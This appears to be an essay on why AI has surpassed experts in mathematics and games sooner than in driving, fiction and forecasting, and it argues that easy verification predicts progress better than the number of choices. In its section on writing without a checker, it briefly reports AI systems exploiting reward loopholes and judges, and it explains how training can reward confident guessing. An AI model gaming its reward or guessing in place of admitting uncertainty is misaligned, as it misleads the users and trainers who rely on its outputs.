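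Lean also checks intermediate results separately, so parts of a long proof can be confirmed before the whole is finished. According to Anthropic, Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents took eleven days to produce a version that Lean accepts. The agents split the work into smaller statements, checked one another's wording and proved the statements in parallel. Anthropic says people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Wiles had already found the main ideas, so the agents' achievement was more in sustaining a long piece of work than in discovering new mathematics.

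The Navier–Stokes problem did require discovery. It had been open for about 90 years, and asks whether the equations of fluid flow can lead from a smooth start to infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's system found that they can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid:

1. On 1 September, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite.
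2. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem, for a fluid without viscosity, in about 50 hours.
3. OpenAI's staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from other problems and gave them the easier solution to start from.
4. The staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used OpenAI's coding tool to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups.
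5. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of some 10,000 agents had a proof. Another model took 17 more hours to put it into Lean and verify it.

The agents used about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. Writing out every possible three-token string once would take about 23,000 times as many, so the agents could have searched only a negligible fraction of the possibilities. They must have started with a very good sense of which ideas were worth trying.

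The agents apparently found the argument before formalising it in Lean, so Lean confirmed the result but probably didn't guide the search. During the search, the system and its operators had to judge for themselves which ideas to pursue. Automatic checking may have helped more during the model's training, if the model was rewarded for correct answers in mathematics, as other reasoning models are.

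The origin of these ideas is disputed. OpenAI began the project after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a related problem. OpenAI acknowledges that they solved that problem first and denies having seen their work. It can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

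Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the points at which the zeta function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge found the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

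No human could read that in a reasonable time, but computers checked it within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains why the result is trustworthy. A checker would also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so the proof uses a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been mathematically proven never to accept a false one. The log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) shows that one of the checkers processed the complete proof in less than 28 minutes.

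*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge thought of combining two very different methods that worked together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, when they had to decide how many times to repeat a certain construction for a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested the square root of X. There were infinitely many possible answers, and Alpöge expects this one to astonish other mathematicians.

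In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have produced the proof without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. The timeline in Alpöge's letter covers only about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, but an earlier failure gives his argument some support. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis when asked to, although the attempt yielded a new partial result about the zeta function. Perhaps Alpöge's guidance, like a prior, raised p from almost nothing to something useful. The models had probably improved by then too, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to Alpöge. The proof is therefore good evidence that a mathematician with AI can exceed mathematicians without it, but weaker evidence about what AI can do alone.

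*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) tested how broad AI's progress in mathematics is, since AI might have solved only famous problems that happen to suit it. It ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in the titles and abstracts of papers. AI, or people with a great deal of help from it, had resolved 95 of the top 300 since May 2026. Historically, mathematicians solved about 1% of such problems a year.

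| Rank of problem | Resolved since May 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 50% |
| 11–30 | 4 | 20% |
| 31–100 | 23 | 33% |
| 101–300 | 63 | 32% |

AI did not take longer to solve the most famous problems than the rest. Explicit counterexamples, which might be easier to search for, make up only a fifth of its results, compared with a quarter of the results people found over the previous decade, so they don't explain most of its success. Some of the newest proofs may still have flaws, but Binder thinks the period would be extraordinary even without several of them.

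Most of these solutions seem to have been cheap. Binder estimates that the nine with usable data cost an average of about $110 in computing, while a single mathematical paper takes a researcher about four and a half months. Formalizing a solution in Lean cost more, about $940. Navier–Stokes was an exception at $2.7 million. These estimates are rough because the laboratories publish little about their computing. The estimates also count only successful attempts. If a system fails on nineteen problems for each one it solves, and each failure costs as much as a success, the true cost per solution is twenty times as high.

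In principle, p explains these successes much better than the number of choices does. But it is little help in forecasting, because nobody knew its value beforehand. When every attempt at a problem has failed, it is hard to tell whether p is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. Williams reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s as late as July and still around 2035 just before the announcement.

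### Writing and facts without a checker

Lean can check that the Riemann proof is correct, but not whether anyone will understand it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide for human readers, written with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. Its second draft, two days after the announcement, had 265 pages. It derives the hypothesis from thirteen other claims but doesn't fully prove any of them. The guide may soon improve, but even with the complete proof available, AI did not quickly produce a good explanation, and no program can check whether an explanation is good.

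Literary writing has the same problem. Suppose a model writes an excellent story once in a thousand attempts. A publisher would have to read all thousand to find it, which would take about eight working weeks at twenty minutes each. An automatic judge could read them in minutes, but it would have to be very accurate. If it correctly identified the excellent story but wrongly praised 1% of the others, it would recommend about eleven stories, ten of them ordinary. A proof checker that accepted one false proof in a hundred would be as unreliable for finding rare correct ones.

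Training a model to score well with such a judge can make matters worse, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more probable, including those the judge overrates. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 cases of AI systems behaving in ways their designers hadn't expected, many of which involved exploiting a loophole in the reward. They argue that models trained on text from the whole internet can be even better at finding and using such loopholes. A story-writing model, for example, might learn to use imagery that its judge wrongly scores as deep.

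The lack of a checker also makes it hard to say when AI has overtaken professional writers. Two novelists can disagree about which story is better without either being wrong, and the verdict may depend on whether we ask critics or ordinary readers. Mathematicians eventually agree on whether a proof is valid, even if they disagree about its beauty.

A long argument about policy or history falls between a proof and a story. Its steps can be right or wrong, but no proof checker can verify them. If each of fifty steps independently has a 99% chance of being right and the conclusion needs all of them, the argument holds only about 61% of the time. A reader who notices that something is wrong may have to go through all fifty to find the fault. Pretraining makes a bad step sound as natural as a good one, so fluency doesn't help the reader tell them apart.

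Factual questions show that a task can be hard even with very few choices. There are only 366 possible birthdays, but if a model has never read an obscure person's birthday, its prior will favour dates in general and not the right one, so p is about 0.3%. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the birthday doesn't follow from anything else the model knows. Asking a thousand times will very probably produce the right date at least once, but the user can't tell which answer is right without looking it up.

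In such cases the best answer is usually "I don't know". Whether a model learns to give it depends on the scoring. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%, and if it loses three points, only above 75%. Reinforcement learning with a simple right-or-wrong checker can therefore encourage guessing. Suppose that in a group of eight answers, seven are "I don't know" and one is a lucky correct guess. Subtracting the group's average score gives the guess +0.875 and each "I don't know" −0.125, so the training makes guessing more likely.

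Being good at proofs doesn't necessarily bring good judgement about uncertain questions. Williams thinks AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mowshowitz reproduces an answer in which Claude gave an effort like Alpöge's a 0.05% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window. Claude also called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated, although an internal version of Claude had helped find the proof.

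## Why have some domains with few choices held out?

A small action space is not enough to make a task easy for AI. Simple puzzle games, driving and yes-or-no questions about the future all offer few choices, but AI was late to succeed at all three, for different reasons.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 135 small puzzle games, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player has up to five keys, an undo button and the option to click a cell. Games that use only keys offer fewer choices per turn than chess. Clicking adds at most 4,096 choices, far fewer than the number of tokens a language model chooses from. The game responds at once to every action, but the player gets no instructions and has to work out what the keys do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning.

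In March 2026 the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. People could solve every game, but a typical tester didn't solve them all, so the gap was smaller than it looks. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished. The scoring also widens the gap by penalizing wasted moves. For each level, it divides the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the AI needed and squares the result, so an AI that needs twice as many actions gets 25%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores. That is still about a hundred times the best model's score.

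To keep luck from helping much, ARC-AGI-3's designers aimed to reject any level, apart from the introductory ones, that random play solved more than once in 10,000 attempts. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, the results of random play were enough to identify the best actions in two thirds of the environments. In ARC-AGI-3, random play provides almost no information about which actions are best, and a level that takes twenty key presses has 5^20, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences.

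People get through such a level by guessing at the rules. Someone presses a key, sees a block move, and then pushes it against a wall to see whether it stops. Each rule learned this way eliminates a huge number of sequences of moves. Models lacked the ability to learn within a single unfamiliar game. AlphaZero also learned chess from scratch, but it played millions of games, and training adjusted its weights along the way. A language model's weights stay fixed while it plays ARC-AGI-3, so whatever it learns about the game has to stay in its context, the text it can refer to as it works.

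The official test setup discarded much of that text. OpenAI found that the setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A chess program could manage without the deleted text, because the board shows nearly everything it needs and its knowledge of chess is in its weights, but a player who doesn't know the rules loses the results of its own experiments. In July, OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it, which developers call compaction. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard setup, without provider-specific settings, to compare models fairly.

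Scores rose quickly after that. The September results below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November results are ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The GPT-5.6 Sol figures are for the public games.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Developer's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
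| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Both the model and the setup mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol had the better memory in July but still failed most of the games, so the later rise to nearly 100% must come mostly from the model. But GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result with the standard setup. The standard setup now lets a model carry notes forward, so the remaining gap of about 30 points partly reflects how well it selects what to write down.

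GPT-6 Astra kept very compact notes, using a shorthand it invented for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. With OpenAI's setup, it needed fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand the rules. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even after it could finish the games.

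The roughly 500 human testers were ordinary members of the public, so these results don't show that AI exceeds expert puzzle-solvers. The 99.9% run also cost around $340 per game, compared with less than $20 for a tester. But cheaper systems are not far behind. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the associated competition, where programs have to run offline, scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which runs an open model on a single graphics card and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. This entry tests hypotheses about the rules a few actions at a time, and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected rules and reusable scripts. It never trained on the test games.

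### Learning from repeated play

The ARC games take people minutes, and their rules are simple once discovered. Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game, tests slower learning. The player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives over several in-game days, and an experienced person takes two to four hours to play the part used for testing. For *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave leading models the rulebook, a card database and a map, and had them play up to 30 times. The models knew that only the last fifth of the games counted, and they could take notes between games. They did not improve, and all stayed far below an experienced human player, who had achieved 20 of the 21 objectives.

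Two weaknesses stood out. The first was tactical. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 often chased objectives without first dealing with the creatures that were hurting them. Damage in Earthborne Rangers removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The models lost 2.1 cards per round to damage and lasted about eight rounds a day. An expert loses about 0.6 and lasts about 15 rounds, while random play loses 3.5 and lasts about five.

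The models also explored too little. Before each game, a player builds a deck of 24 cards, and the best deck might achieve twice as much as the worst. There are 32 basic types of deck, and a player with 24 practice games could try most of them, but some models used the same type every time. A good strategy guide written by a person gained them only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so the trouble was not just that they took poor notes. (A later, more detailed guide helped more.)

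By autumn these results were out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, GPT-6 Astra and later models score above the median human on average, and occasionally as high as the best one. The human scores come from a study in which 13 people completed up to 60 hours of paid play under nearly the same conditions. Epoch AI reports that GPT-6 Astra at first got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch AI then banned the card because the test was meant to measure learning in general, not whether a model could find one trick.

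A high score doesn't prove that a model learned anything, since it might have played well from the start, so Epoch AI compares a model's best result after eight practice games with its result without practice. In July the difference was about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games, by almost as much as people do. People's gains may be somewhat overstated, because their first two games were the baseline and they knew those games didn't count.

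Slay the Spire, a single-player video game in which the player fights monsters with a deck of cards, followed a similar course. The player typically chooses among about five cards each turn, but adding a weak card to the deck early on may lose them the game an hour later. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that they win at most 20% at the hardest setting. Specialists win most of their runs at the hardest setting of the original game, so the best people are probably still ahead. Hands are the same size at both settings, but a player can make fewer small misjudgements at the hardest one and still win.

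### Driving

A driver makes only two continuous choices at any moment: how far to turn the wheel and how hard to accelerate or brake. In 2007, six driverless cars finished a race through mock city streets, organised by the American military research agency DARPA, and Google started a driverless car project in 2009. But Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, did not open fully driverless rides to the general public until 2020, and then only in part of Phoenix, Arizona.

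The hard part of automating driving was matching the low human rate of fatal crashes, not handling ordinary driving. In the United States, one person dies in traffic for about every 80 million miles driven. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 2.7 million hours of driving. If we count ten steering and speed decisions per second, people make about 100 billion decisions for each death. Many individual drivers are bad, but the human baseline is still very high, and a program that handles 99.99% of situations correctly falls far short of it.

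The situations that matter are also too rare to learn from quickly. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was at least as safe as people. They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has exactly that rate, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is about e^(−1.09*n*/100,000,000), which falls to 5% at 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance, and they would need to drive farther if anyone died. A new version of the software could behave differently, which would make the old miles less informative.

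A Go program can lose a million games during training and waste only electricity. A driverless car can't learn about children running into the road by hitting them, so developers have to rely on recorded human driving, simulators and test drivers who take over. Simulators help a great deal, but a simulated street contains only the kinds of events that somebody recorded or thought of. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The car braked but hit her. It then misjudged the collision as a blow to its side and followed its routine of pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet. A human driver would almost certainly have known that someone was under the car. Cruise's cars had driven millions of uneventful miles, but after this one mistake in an unforeseen situation, California suspended the company's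 permits within weeks. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

Driverless cars appear to be considerably safer than people where they operate now. In *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) examined 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without anyone at the wheel. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Serious crashes are so rare that the first figure could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 99%. At the human rate, we would expect fewer than one death in that distance, so the study is too small to compare deaths. Kusano and most of the other authors worked for Waymo, though the crash reports they used are public. The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their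 phones, so a sober and careful driver would be harder to beat.

### Moravec's argument

The misjudgement by Cruise's car fits an old explanation of why some tasks that look easy are hard for machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could already play checkers and do well on intelligence tests, but lacked the perception and mobility of a one-year-old child. He argued that evolution explains this. Natural selection has been improving animals' ability to see, move and grasp for hundreds of millions of years, but abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and has had little time to improve. We find walking across a cluttered room easier than chess because a large part of the brain evolved to do it extremely well, while no part evolved for chess.

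The argument is more about how well people do a task than how hard the task is. Two tasks could take the same amount of computation, and AI could still surpass people at one decades before the other, if people are far from the best possible performance at the first and close to it at the second. For the same reason, Erdil expects AI to match people at science before it matches them at movement.

Evolution can't be the whole explanation. Recognising objects is as old a skill as any, but in 2015 neural networks trained on more than a million labelled photographs made fewer errors than a trained human volunteer at sorting pictures from the ImageNet collection into a thousand categories. There is no comparable record of how it feels to fold a shirt, and a robot can collect new experience only as fast as it can move its arms. Scarce data may therefore explain the slow progress of robots just as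 well as evolution does, but the two explanations lead to different predictions. If data is the main obstacle, robots should improve quickly once enough of them are at work.

A result from the company Physical Intelligence gives the second explanation some support. In November 2025 it presented π\*0.6, a model that controls a robot with two arms. The model first learns from human demonstrations. The robot then practises while people step in to correct it. A second network learns to estimate how close each attempt is to success, and the model uses these estimates to favour the actions that brought it closer. On some of the hardest tasks, this practice more than doubled the number of completed tasks per hour and roughly halved the failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours in a day. This is progress, but a new café employee learns the same job within days and can also do other tasks, such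 as wiping the tables, so people are still well ahead in the range of tasks they can do.

### Yes-or-no forecasts

Questions such as "Will these two countries be at war by December?" have the smallest possible action space, if we ignore that forecasters answer with a probability. Humans didn't evolve a special talent for them. The trouble is that feedback may take months to arrive and is not very informative when it does. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been perfect.

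A calculation shows how weak this signal is. Forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Suppose every event in a contest has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The better forecaster's expected advantage is 0.01 per question, but luck moves the difference on a single question by about 0.09 in either direction. After fifty questions, the worse forecaster is still ahead about 22% of the time. The better one needs roughly 230 questions to have a 95% chance of leading.

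The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest of about fifty questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a program from the start-up Preseen came third, which is close to a tie with so few questions. The leading programs are language models with added software that guides them through a long research process, in which several copies read and compare sources. A program's forecast can take five minutes and cost a few dollars, while a professional might work on the same question for weeks.

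Larger samples put the best people slightly ahead. The blogger Scott Alexander collects approximate scores on a scale derived from Metaculus's results in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*

| Forecaster | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Answering 50% to everything | −20 |
| Average person | 0 |
| Best model without added software | 20 |
| Combined forecast of many Metaculus users | 25 |
| Best AI forecasting system | 30 |
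| Professional forecasters | 35 |
| Best human team, in good conditions | 40–50 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 |

Alexander admits that some of these figures are rough guesses. In mid-2026, the trend suggested that AI would catch up with the professionals around the beginning of 2027. AI may already be ahead in finance, where data are plentiful and results come quickly. Preseen's program beat every human entrant in a Metaculus tournament on financial markets, and the company reports that the program turned $35 into about $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Such profits also depend on speed, since a program can look for mistaken prices in hundreds of markets at once. They therefore don't prove better judgement on any one question.

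### Room above the best forecasters

AI may not be able to forecast much better than the best people, if they are already close to the limit of what anyone could know. Narayanan and Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves. The computer scientist Daniel Reeves makes a similar case from a study he co-wrote in 2010. It found that prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, were only 3% to 6% more accurate than simple statistical models at predicting sports results and film revenues. If thousands of people with money at stake could barely improve on a simple model, there may have been little room for better predictions.

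Alexander replies that sport is a misleading example, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, and nobody would watch a sport whose results were easy to predict. Forecasting scores support this objection. In the sports study, the markets' Brier score was about 0.04 better than always answering 50%. Professional forecasters on Metaculus, where questions are mostly geopolitical, do about 0.13 better, which is about three times the improvement that the sports results would suggest was possible.

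Alexander uses three comparisons to estimate how good AI could become at forecasting. If AI improves on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, it would score 56. If it improves on the elite forecasting team Samotsvety by as much as that team improved on earlier professionals, it would score 65. The third comparison is with chess, where programs can now give a top player an advantage of more than two pawns and still win. A similar lead in forecasting would mean a score of about 85.

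He then converts these scores into probabilities. If a prediction market gave an event a 50% chance and it happened, the three hypothetical systems would on average have given it 54%, 56% and 62%. These figures rest on analogies rather than measurements, and the chess comparison is especially doubtful because chance plays a large part in forecasting and none in chess. But even the most optimistic figure is far from certainty. Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go well beyond the best people, and his figures show that such a lead might still look modest.

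A modest lead would also take a long time to confirm. Suppose every event has a 54% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 54% while another always says 50%. The better forecaster would need about 1,700 questions to have a 95% chance of being ahead. AI could therefore exceed human experts at forecasting for a year or more before anyone could demonstrate it from public tournaments.

### Where the experts were weak

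In other yes-or-no predictions, simple formulas were matching or beating experts before computers were common. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared the judgement of trained professionals with formulas, most of which a person could work out with pencil and paper. The questions included whether a student would do well, whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole and whether a patient would recover. In all but one of the studies, the formula did at least as well as the professionals, and often better.

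The psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested a particularly simple formula in 1965. Clinicians often had to decide from a long personality questionnaire whether a patient was psychotic or neurotic, which was then a basic distinction in psychiatry. Goldberg's formula adds the scores on three of the questionnaire's scales, subtracts the scores on two others, and predicts psychosis if the result is 45 or more. On 861 patients it was right 70% of the time. The 29 clinicians who judged the same questionnaires averaged 62%, and the best reached 67%.

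*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 such comparisons from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and professionals in only 6% to 16%. More experienced professionals did no better against the formulas than less experienced ones. Professionals did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, probably because a vivid impression distracted them from duller but more useful facts.

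*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) explains why experience helps in some professions and not in others. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement and Klein had studied skilled experts such as firefighters, and they wrote the paper to find out where they disagreed. They concluded that people can develop reliable intuition if the situation contains regular signs of what will happen next and they have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, and so do nurses who learn to spot infections in premature babies. People who pick stocks or make long-range political predictions do not, though they often feel just as confident.

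Kahneman and Klein's conditions complicate the popular rule's claim about feedback. Fast and reliable feedback makes a task easier for a machine to learn, but it also makes the human experts better, so it could make AI overtake them either sooner or later. Programs needed almost fifty years to beat the champion at chess, which has excellent feedback, while a sum of five numbers was enough to beat clinicians at prediction, where feedback is poor. The formula did need records of past patients and their outcomes, but a statistician can take these from a file in an afternoon. A clinician sees the outcomes one at a time over decades, if at all, and weighs the same evidence differently from one day to the next.

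Meehl pointed out that people can do better than a formula when they know a relevant fact that it leaves out. If a formula correctly predicts that a certain professor goes to the cinema almost every Friday, anyone who knows that he broke his leg on Thursday can make a better prediction for that week. A human driver has the same advantage when something happens that no engineer foresaw. In clinical work, however, such cases were uncommon, and professionals who were free to overrule a formula usually did so too often and made the predictions worse.

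In political forecasting, whether AI exceeds human experts depends heavily on which people it is compared with. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 professional commentators and advisers over about two decades. He found that simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did better than most of them. AI has yet to overtake a different group of forecasters, whom tournaments selected from thousands of volunteers by scoring them on hundreds of questions. The scoring also gave these forecasters feedback that most political experts never get.

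## Does fast and reliable checking predict better than size?

AI has gone further beyond people in mathematics than in forecasting, even though a mathematician can choose among infinitely many next steps in a proof and a forecaster often chooses only between yes and no. One likely reason is that a computer can check even a very long proof within about a day, while checking a forecast may take months. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed the general rule that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He adds that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

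Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. Graded reward: the check can rank solutions, and doesn't just accept or reject them.

One of his examples is fitting eleven identical hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. A program can measure any arrangement immediately, and even a small reduction in the outer hexagon's size counts as an improvement. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has language models propose programs and keeps the ones that score best. In 2025 it reduced the smallest known side length of the outer hexagon from 3.943 to 3.931.

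Wei's explanation is that neural networks learn most when a task has these properties, because training can then make many adjustments quickly, each with a clear signal. By rough arithmetic, a laboratory that keeps a thousand five-second checks running at once gets about 17 million verdicts a day, while a thousand two-year drug trials running in parallel yield fewer than two a day on average. Noise makes each verdict less informative. If a checker errs at random 10% of the time, training needs about 1.6 times as many verdicts to compensate. If it errs 40% of the time, training needs about 25 times as many.

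Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, described a similar idea in a November 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025). Karpathy considers verifiability the most predictive feature of a task because it determines how much an AI can practise. The system must be able to start again after a failed attempt and make many attempts, and an automatic process must reward each one. Wei's list doesn't include starting again, which is easy in a game or a proof but impossible after a car has hit somebody.

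Like the size of an action space, verifiability depends partly on how people set up the task, and Wei points out that they can improve it in advance. Checking an answer in a mathematics competition takes almost no work once someone has written an answer key, and a good set of tests makes a program similarly easy to check. The wording of a task matters too. A claim that a program has a particular security flaw is usually easy to check, because one successful attack proves it, but a claim that the program has no flaws is harder to check because it covers every possible input. Some answers are also much easier to give than to check. Wei's example is a diet of nothing but bison and broccoli, which would take years to test. A forecaster therefore has to ask whether a good checker exists and, if not, how hard it would be to build one.

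### Comparing the two predictors

The table compares the number of choices with the quality of checking for eight tasks from earlier sections. The entries on checking are rough judgements.

| Task | Choices at one decision | Fast and reliable checking? | AI compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical prediction | often 2 | no | simple formulas level or ahead by 1954 |
| Go | 250 | yes | ahead in 2016 |
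| Protein structure prediction | continuous | only against stored structures | ahead in 2020 |
| Stratego | 22 | yes | ahead in 2025 |
| Driving | 2 continuous | not for rare, fatal crashes | safer than average drivers in Waymo's areas by 2025 |
| Mathematical proof | unlimited | yes, with Lean | helped resolve 95 of 300 leading problems in 2026 |
| Political forecasting | 2 | no | slightly behind the best in mid-2026 |
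| Fiction | about 100,000 tokens | no | no agreed answer |

The number of choices barely predicts the order here, since tasks with two options come both first and near the end. The quality of checking predicts it better, as proofs and stories show most clearly. A language model chooses from the same vocabulary at each step of both, and a story can be as long as a proof, but Lean can check only the proof.

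But checking can't explain the whole order in which AI overtook experts. A win can be checked as reliably in Stratego as in Go, yet AI mastered Stratego nine years later because its hidden information required a new method. Clinical prediction is an exception for a different reason: the verifier's law is about how easily AI learns a task, and a formula that has learned only a little can still overtake experts who predict poorly.

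### A forecast from 2023

All these comparisons benefit from hindsight, so a forecast made in advance is a better test. In June 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, predicted what a leading language model would be able to do in 2030. He expected it to be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics, and possibly at protein engineering. He thought it would have the greatest effect on tasks that meet three conditions:

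1. They use skills at which the model is strong compared with people.
2. They need only outside data that someone can collect quickly and easily, without costly physical experiments.
3. They divide in advance into parts that the model can do reliably, or they have clear, automatic measures of success that can steer it.

None of the three conditions concerns the number of choices. How strong a model is compared with people depends on its prior and on the human baseline, while quick data and automatic measures of success are forms of feedback. Steinhardt thought mathematics research met all three, because it takes only thinking and writing, and we know when someone has proved a theorem.

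| Forecast that Steinhardt made or quoted | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 92% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 2025 (Metaculus) | OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% in 2024 |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2028 (Metaculus median) | Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level in July 2025 |
| Better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems by 2030 | very probably true in 2026 |
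| Superhuman at coding by 2030 | true of most contests, only partly true of professional work in late 2026 |

The mathematics forecast came true about four years early. The coding forecast is harder to score. When Steinhardt wrote, DeepMind's AlphaCode was about as good as the median competitor on the contest site Codeforces, and in February 2025 OpenAI reported that o3 had a higher rating than 99.8% of competitors. Results on professional work are more uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as described by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, measured how much agents help the company's own researchers. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. Tests can measure the speed and output of such code, so these failures are hard to explain with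 the verifier's law too.

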